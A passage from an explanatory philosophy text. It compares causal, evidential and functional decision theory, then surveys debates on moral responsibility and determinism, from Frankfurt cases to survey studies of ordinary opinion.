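For the two chess computers, changing one machine's act gave a different amount of credit from changing the program's output. The difference can also change which act is best. The online essay *Can you control the past?* considers two perfect copies of a deterministic program that receive the same inputs and must act without hearing from each other. Suppose each can keep £1 or have £10 paid to the other copy, and both choose to pay. Measured by one copy's own money, the credit for paying is as follows.

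| What we change | Gets by paying | Would have got by keeping | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| This copy's act alone | £10 | £11 | −£1 |
| The program's output | £10 | £1 | £9 |

Causal decision theory uses the first row and recommends keeping the £1, so two copies that follow it end up with £1 each. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, uses the second row. It treats the choice as setting the output of a calculation and counts everything that depends on that output, wherever it happens. Two copies that follow it both pay and get £10 each. If Tomasik's Alice and Bob ran the same program, they would likewise compare 3 chickens with 4 and both press green.

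*Can you control the past?* argues that each copy can in this sense control what the other does, even if they are light-years apart and no signal passes between them. The essay calls this "extremely weird", and it is if control means causing something, but it is less weird if control means only that the two copies can't make different choices.

Evidential decision theory also recommends paying, since paying is certain evidence that the other copy pays. The two theories differ when an act is correlated with an outcome for some other reason. Cartwright's teachers who bought a certain insurance policy lived longer, so buying it may be good news about one's health. But changing the output of a buyer's calculation wouldn't change her health, so functional decision theory gives her no reason to buy the policy. (Evidentialists usually reply that she already knows enough about her health for the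 purchase to be no further news.)

Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor worked by running a copy of the agent's reasoning. It also seems to recommend Bet 2 in Ahmed's case. Whether the ancient state of the world leads to Bet 2 depends on the result of the gambler's calculation, so P would have been false if that result had been different.

The main technical objection to the theory is that this answer relies on a strange supposition. A program's output, given its inputs, is a mathematical fact. Supposing that it had given a different output is like supposing that 7 + 5 had been 13, and there is no agreed account of what else would then have been true. The five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can go wrong when it uses ordinary logic to reason about such suppositions.

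The theory also needs a rule for how similar two processes must be to count as the same calculation, since a predictor may use only a rough model of the agent.

MacAskill objects that functional decision theory can recommend a pointless death. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will kill you if you take that box. A predictor who is almost never wrong simulated you long ago and put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. The theory recommends the left-hand box because, if your calculation had that output, the simulation would almost certainly have had it too, there would have been no bomb, and you would have saved $100. A defender can say that agents who reason this way do better on average, since they hardly ever see a bomb. But you can see one, and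 if we change only your act, taking the right-hand box saves your life for $100.

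## Deciding whether praise or blame is deserved

We can know exactly what difference a person made and still not know whether to blame them. Suppose Kurt takes John's lunch from the cafeteria and John goes hungry. If nobody else would have taken it, Kurt's counterfactual credit is minus one lunch, whatever his reasons. But few people would blame him if he had mistaken John's bag for his own, or if somebody had brainwashed him into taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), which discusses Kurt, counts people as morally responsible for an act if praise, gratitude, blame or resentment would be a proper response to it.

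Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame allows for what Kurt didn't know, but it would not excuse him if a bully had forced him to take the lunch. Determinism seems to give everybody an excuse like being forced, because nobody could have acted differently given the past and the laws of nature.

### The consequence argument

*Incompatibilists* hold that nobody would be responsible for anything if determinism were true, and *compatibilists* deny this. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known case for the incompatibilist side. Applied to Rosa, it goes:

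1. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that Rosa closed the valve.
2. The state of the world in 1900 was not up to Rosa.
3. The laws of nature are not up to Rosa.
4. If some facts are not up to a person, nothing that they jointly entail is up to that person. *(Compatibilists usually reject this step.)*
5. So if determinism is true, it was not up to Rosa whether she closed the valve.

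Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes a short version of the argument, in which van Inwagen goes straight from the past and the laws to our acts without stating step 4.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to step 4 in 1996. Suppose Rosa has a coin in her pocket and doesn't toss it. She can't control how a coin lands, so it isn't up to her that it didn't land heads, and it isn't up to her that it didn't land tails. That it didn't land heads and didn't land tails entails that it didn't land on either side, but this was up to her, because she could have tossed it.

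Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by counting a fact as "not up to Rosa" only if it would have stayed true whichever available action she took. The coin is no longer a counterexample, since it might have landed heads if she had tossed it. But steps 2 and 3 are now claims about what would have been true had she acted otherwise, and compatibilists can deny one of them. On Lewis's view, a law would have failed if she had left the valve open, so step 3 is false, though she could not have *caused* the failure. On Dorr's view, the distant past would have been very slightly different, so step 2 is false. Incompatibilists find both denials incredible. The argument is therefore only as strong as the claim that the past and the laws would both have stayed the same if she had acted otherwise, which is the claim that made counterfactuals puzzling under determinism.

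Step 5 is about choice. To draw a conclusion about blame, incompatibilists usually add the *principle of alternative possibilities*: people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. The principle needs a small amendment for people like Tom, who can't stop himself from punching someone when drunk but could have decided not to drink. Having an alternative at that earlier time is enough to satisfy the amended principle.

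### The watcher who did nothing

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. In his first example, Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with terrible consequences unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only on his earlier decision. The threat doesn't excuse him, because it isn't why he acted.

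One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the punishment. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a watcher called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against the act, Black would make him decide in favour, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

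Let J be 1 if Jones decides on his own to perform the act, B be 1 if Black steps in, and A be 1 if the act occurs:

B = not J  
A = J or B

If we set J to 0, Black steps in and A is still 1. Jones's decision therefore fails the but-for test, and his counterfactual credit for the result is zero. The case has the same structure as Suzy's throw, with Black as the preempted backup. If we hold B at its actual value of 0 and set J to 0, the act doesn't occur, so Jones's decision is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

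Frankfurt explains the case similarly. Taking Black out of the story would not change what Jones did or why, so it would be odd to cite Black as an excuse. Frankfurt's replacement principle is that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

### Did Jones have an alternative after all?

The model had to include separate variables for Jones's own decision and for the act, and some defenders of the old principle think his alternative lies in the difference between the two. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he could have avoided doing it *on his own*. Philosophers call this a "flicker of freedom". Frankfurt's allies reply that it is too slight to matter, because in the alternative story Jones doesn't do anything better and Black just makes him perform the same act.

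A more influential objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If the presence or absence of the twitch guarantees the decision that follows, an earlier state of Jones has already determined what he will decide. Incompatibilists will then deny that he is responsible, and Frankfurt can't assume that he is without begging the question. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided the other way after Black had checked his face, so he had a real alternative.

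John Martin Fischer accepts the first possibility and doesn't insist that Jones is responsible. He argues that if Jones isn't, Black can't be the reason, because Black never intervened. Yet Black's presence is enough to rule out any alternative, so the lack of alternatives can't by itself excuse people. This seems right, though an incompatibilist can still say that determinism excuses Jones in some other way.

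Other replies try to remove the alternative without determining the decision. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is considering whether to cheat on his taxes. He would decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe cheat if it detected such a reason. None occurs, and Joe cheats on his own. The device did not need a sign that he was going to cheat. Joe could perhaps have thought harder about morality, but that would only have set off the device.

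Alfred Mele and David Robb proposed a version without a sign. Black has started a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it himself at that moment. But a brain in which every other decision is blocked may be no different from one whose decision is determined. Joe's case seems more convincing than this one.

Some compatibilists would rather keep the principle. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad way to defend compatibilism. Compatibilists could instead say that responsibility requires only a *general* ability to do otherwise. A healthy driver stranded miles from any car still has the ability to drive, and Jones, whose brain Black left alone, still has the ability to decide differently. Determinism doesn't remove such abilities. The chess program that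 castled in 40 of 100 slightly varied runs had a general ability to castle in the game where it didn't. Incompatibilists answer that a general ability is little use to someone who could not have exercised it at the time.

Even if Frankfurt is right that Jones is responsible though he couldn't have done otherwise, determinism may still rule out responsibility. Black never intervenes in Jones's decision, whereas under determinism the past and the laws of nature actually produce the decision. Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's point for this reason.

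Incompatibilists also have a "direct" argument, which has no premise about alternatives. It relies on the premise that if you are not responsible for something, you are not responsible for its inevitable consequences. In Mark Ravizza's counterexample, another backup case, Betty sets off explosives that start an avalanche and destroy an enemy camp. Unknown to her, an eroding glacier would otherwise have caused an avalanche that destroyed the camp at the same time. The destruction was an inevitable consequence of the erosion, for which nobody is responsible, but Betty still seems responsible for the destruction. An incompatibilist can restrict the premise to cases with a single route to the outcome, which avoids the counterexample but still covers ordinary determined acts.

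### Responding to reasons

If Jones can be responsible without having alternatives, something about the way he reached his decision must make him so. Fischer and Ravizza proposed that it is the kind of process that produced the decision. People have *guidance control* over an act if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. To test whether a process responds to reasons, we keep the process the same, change the reasons, and see whether the act changes. Suppose Jones voted for the Republican after thinking it over. If he had seen much stronger reasons to vote for the Democrat, the same kind of thinking would have led him to do so. We leave Black out of the test because his device is not part of Jones's thinking. A process can respond to reasons even if it is deterministic.

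The test resembles the one for agents. Under that test, Rosa differs from a stone because she would have left the valve open if closing it had flooded the floor. To deserve blame, however, a person must also recognise moral reasons, which a mouse looking for cheese doesn't do.

It is hard to say how responsive to reasons the process must be. Fischer and Ravizza require a person to recognise a sensible pattern of reasons, but to act on only one sufficient reason for doing otherwise in some possible situation. Mele's counterexample is a man whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for years. He misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would run outside if the house were on fire. Because he would act on that one reason to leave, the theory seems to imply that he is responsible for missing the wedding. A stricter requirement would excuse him, but it might also excuse ordinary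 weak-willed people.

Saying that only the actual process matters is also in some tension with testing that process by what would have happened in other situations. In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), Carolina Sartorio tries to remove this tension. She argues that whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the act, but that these causes include *absences* of reasons. Rosa closed the valve because she heard the water and because there was no notice warning her that the valve fed the sprinklers. A guard with a compulsion to close valves would have ignored any notice, so the absence of one is not among the causes of his act. The two guards therefore differ in what actually caused them to act, and we don't need to say that freedom also depends on unrealised possibilities.

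This handles Frankfurt's case because Black was not a cause of what Jones did. But we would ordinarily find out whether the missing notice was a cause by asking what Rosa would have done if it had been there. Sartorio can reply that the counterfactual only helps us identify the causes. Her theory is then subject to the disputes about what counts as an actual cause, including whether absences can be causes.

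### Two arguments that nobody deserves blame

Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that no account of this kind can succeed. People do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for an act they must be responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that led to it. They must therefore have chosen to be that way. But they could only have chosen on the basis of preferences they already had, and they would have to be responsible for those too, and so on in a series that nobody can complete. Chance doesn't help, because no one is responsible for a random change in their character either.

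This regress differs from the one about causes. Earlier causes of Rosa's act don't reduce her counterfactual credit, but Strawson asks whether she *deserves* anything, and he thinks that requires having made herself. His critics reject that requirement. Nobody excuses Kurt on the grounds that he didn't create his own character, and children plausibly become responsible by degrees as they learn to understand reasons. Daniel Dennett compares the regress to arguing that mammals don't exist, since every mammal has a mammal for a mother and the line of mothers can't be endless.

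Strawson had in mind a kind of responsibility that could make it just to punish some people in hell and reward others in heaven. He argues convincingly that this kind would require people to have created themselves, but it is much less clear that Rosa must have done so to deserve her employer's thanks.

Pereboom's argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) starts from cases of manipulation. In all four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White from selfish motives, after thinking it over in a way that responds to reasons.

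1. Neuroscientists directly control Plum's states of mind from moment to moment, and make him reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would usually reason selfishly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Most people would excuse Plum in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation for this is that factors beyond Plum's control determined the murder in every case.

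Some critics look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. Fischer and Ravizza hold people responsible only if the process that produces their action is their own, so Plum might not be responsible when others control him from moment to moment. It might also matter that the neuroscientists are agents with plans, unlike the early universe. Pereboom replies that we would still excuse Plum if a machine that formed by chance controlled him instead.

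Michael McKenna prefers to run the series backwards, starting with an ordinary person who murders for gain. That person seems responsible, and we don't normally check whether determinism is true before saying so. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, Plum is responsible in the first case too. That is hard to accept when a team of scientists is controlling him, but our reaction may be unreliable because the case is so strange. The series shows that a compatibilist has to find a relevant difference or accept an unwelcome verdict, but it doesn't show which end to start from.

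### Blame for the sake of its effects

Someone who rejects the idea of desert can still praise and blame people. On the *forward-looking* view, praise and blame are justified by the good they do. A bonus for Rosa, for example, is justified if it encourages the other guards. Pereboom defends a view of this type, on which blame can be a moral protest that aims to protect people, repair a relationship or improve the wrongdoer's character. He would detain dangerous criminals for roughly the reason that we quarantine people with infectious diseases, and would treat them as well as safety allows.

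This view is compatible with determinism and explains many ordinary excuses. For example, it explains why we excuse Kurt for an honest mistake, since blaming him would hardly make him more honest.

The standard objection is that blaming the innocent might also do good. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless a sheriff punishes someone for a crime, and he can't find the criminal. If he frames and hangs an innocent man, one person dies instead of five, so the hanging saves four lives compared with doing nothing. If only effects matter, the hanging seems to be the right choice.

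A defender can reply that the sheriff might be found out, and that people who feared being framed would stop trusting the courts. These are good reasons not to frame anyone in practice, but they no longer apply if we suppose that the secret is safe. Manuel Vargas gives a better answer by applying the test to the whole practice of praise and blame. The practice is worth having because it makes people more sensitive to moral reasons, which it can do only if it distinguishes wrongdoers from everyone else. Individual judgments then follow the rules of the practice, which forbid blaming the innocent.

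This still doesn't explain why the sheriff should follow the rule on the one occasion when breaking it would save four lives. Pereboom can appeal to a right not to be used merely as a means, which doesn't depend on desert. Adding such a right seems necessary, but the view then no longer rests on effects alone.

### What people say about determinism

Philosophers on both sides have claimed that ordinary opinion supports them. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, tested this with undergraduates at the University of Utah. The students read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything, and Universe B, where human decisions are an exception. More than 90% thought our universe was more like B.

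Some students then had to say whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72% said that he was fully morally responsible. When the murder was described in one sentence, 50% said so. The samples were small, with only 41 people in the comparison between the one-sentence version and the abstract question.

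Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill kept people from applying their own theory, so they asked about two specific offenders in Universe A. A clear majority thought a rapist could be fully responsible, but most thought a tax cheat could not. Both questions concerned a particular person, so the difference seems to come from emotion. In a last experiment, the researchers showed 19 people the conflict between the abstract and concrete answers and asked them to choose. Ten kept the abstract principle and nine kept the judgment about Bill.

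Later work supports the pattern better than it supports emotion as the explanation. The review *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) describes the same split between abstract questions and concrete cases of wrongdoing. But *Moral Responsibility and Free Will* (Feltz and Cova, 2014) combined the results of many studies and concluded that emotion had little effect on these judgments.

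The incompatibilist answers may also come from a misunderstanding of determinism. Nahmias and Murray (2010), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, found that many people who gave these answers had taken determinism to mean that a person's own beliefs and desires make no difference to what happens. That is closer to fatalism than to determinism, and compatibilists would agree that it rules out responsibility.

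*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen et al., 2019) reports a much larger survey, of 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. Each person read one of two stories. In the first, determinism is true and Bill kills his family with a bomb. In the second, which follows Frankfurt, scientists have put a chip in Martin's brain and will make him kill his friend Adam if he decides not to, but Martin decides on his own to kill him. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for people who passed a comprehension check.

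| | Martin (idle watchers) | Bill (determinism) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Control | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Blame | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Punishment deserved | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Most people therefore agreed with Frankfurt about the watchers. People were divided about whether Bill acted freely and tended to deny that he had control, but on average they still blamed him and thought he deserved punishment. The murders differ in other ways too, so determinism may not explain the whole gap between the columns.

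The gap was also much smaller in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, where people assigned similar blame and punishment to both killers. In Asia as elsewhere, people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were less likely to say that Bill acted freely, though the correlation was weak (−0.16).

The comprehension check removed 31% of those who read about Bill, compared with about one in eight of those who read about Martin. Many of them had rejected the story's statement that earlier events brought about Bill's decision. Hannikainen and colleagues repeated the analysis with everyone included, and many of the results, including the main one, stayed the same. But if a third of readers can't or won't imagine a determined decision, it is hard to know how fully the others imagined one.

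Professional philosophers are less evenly split. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), about 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. About 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out, and about 11% thought there is no free will. The question did not mention desert, so some of the 59% may agree with Pereboom that nobody deserves to suffer for what they did.
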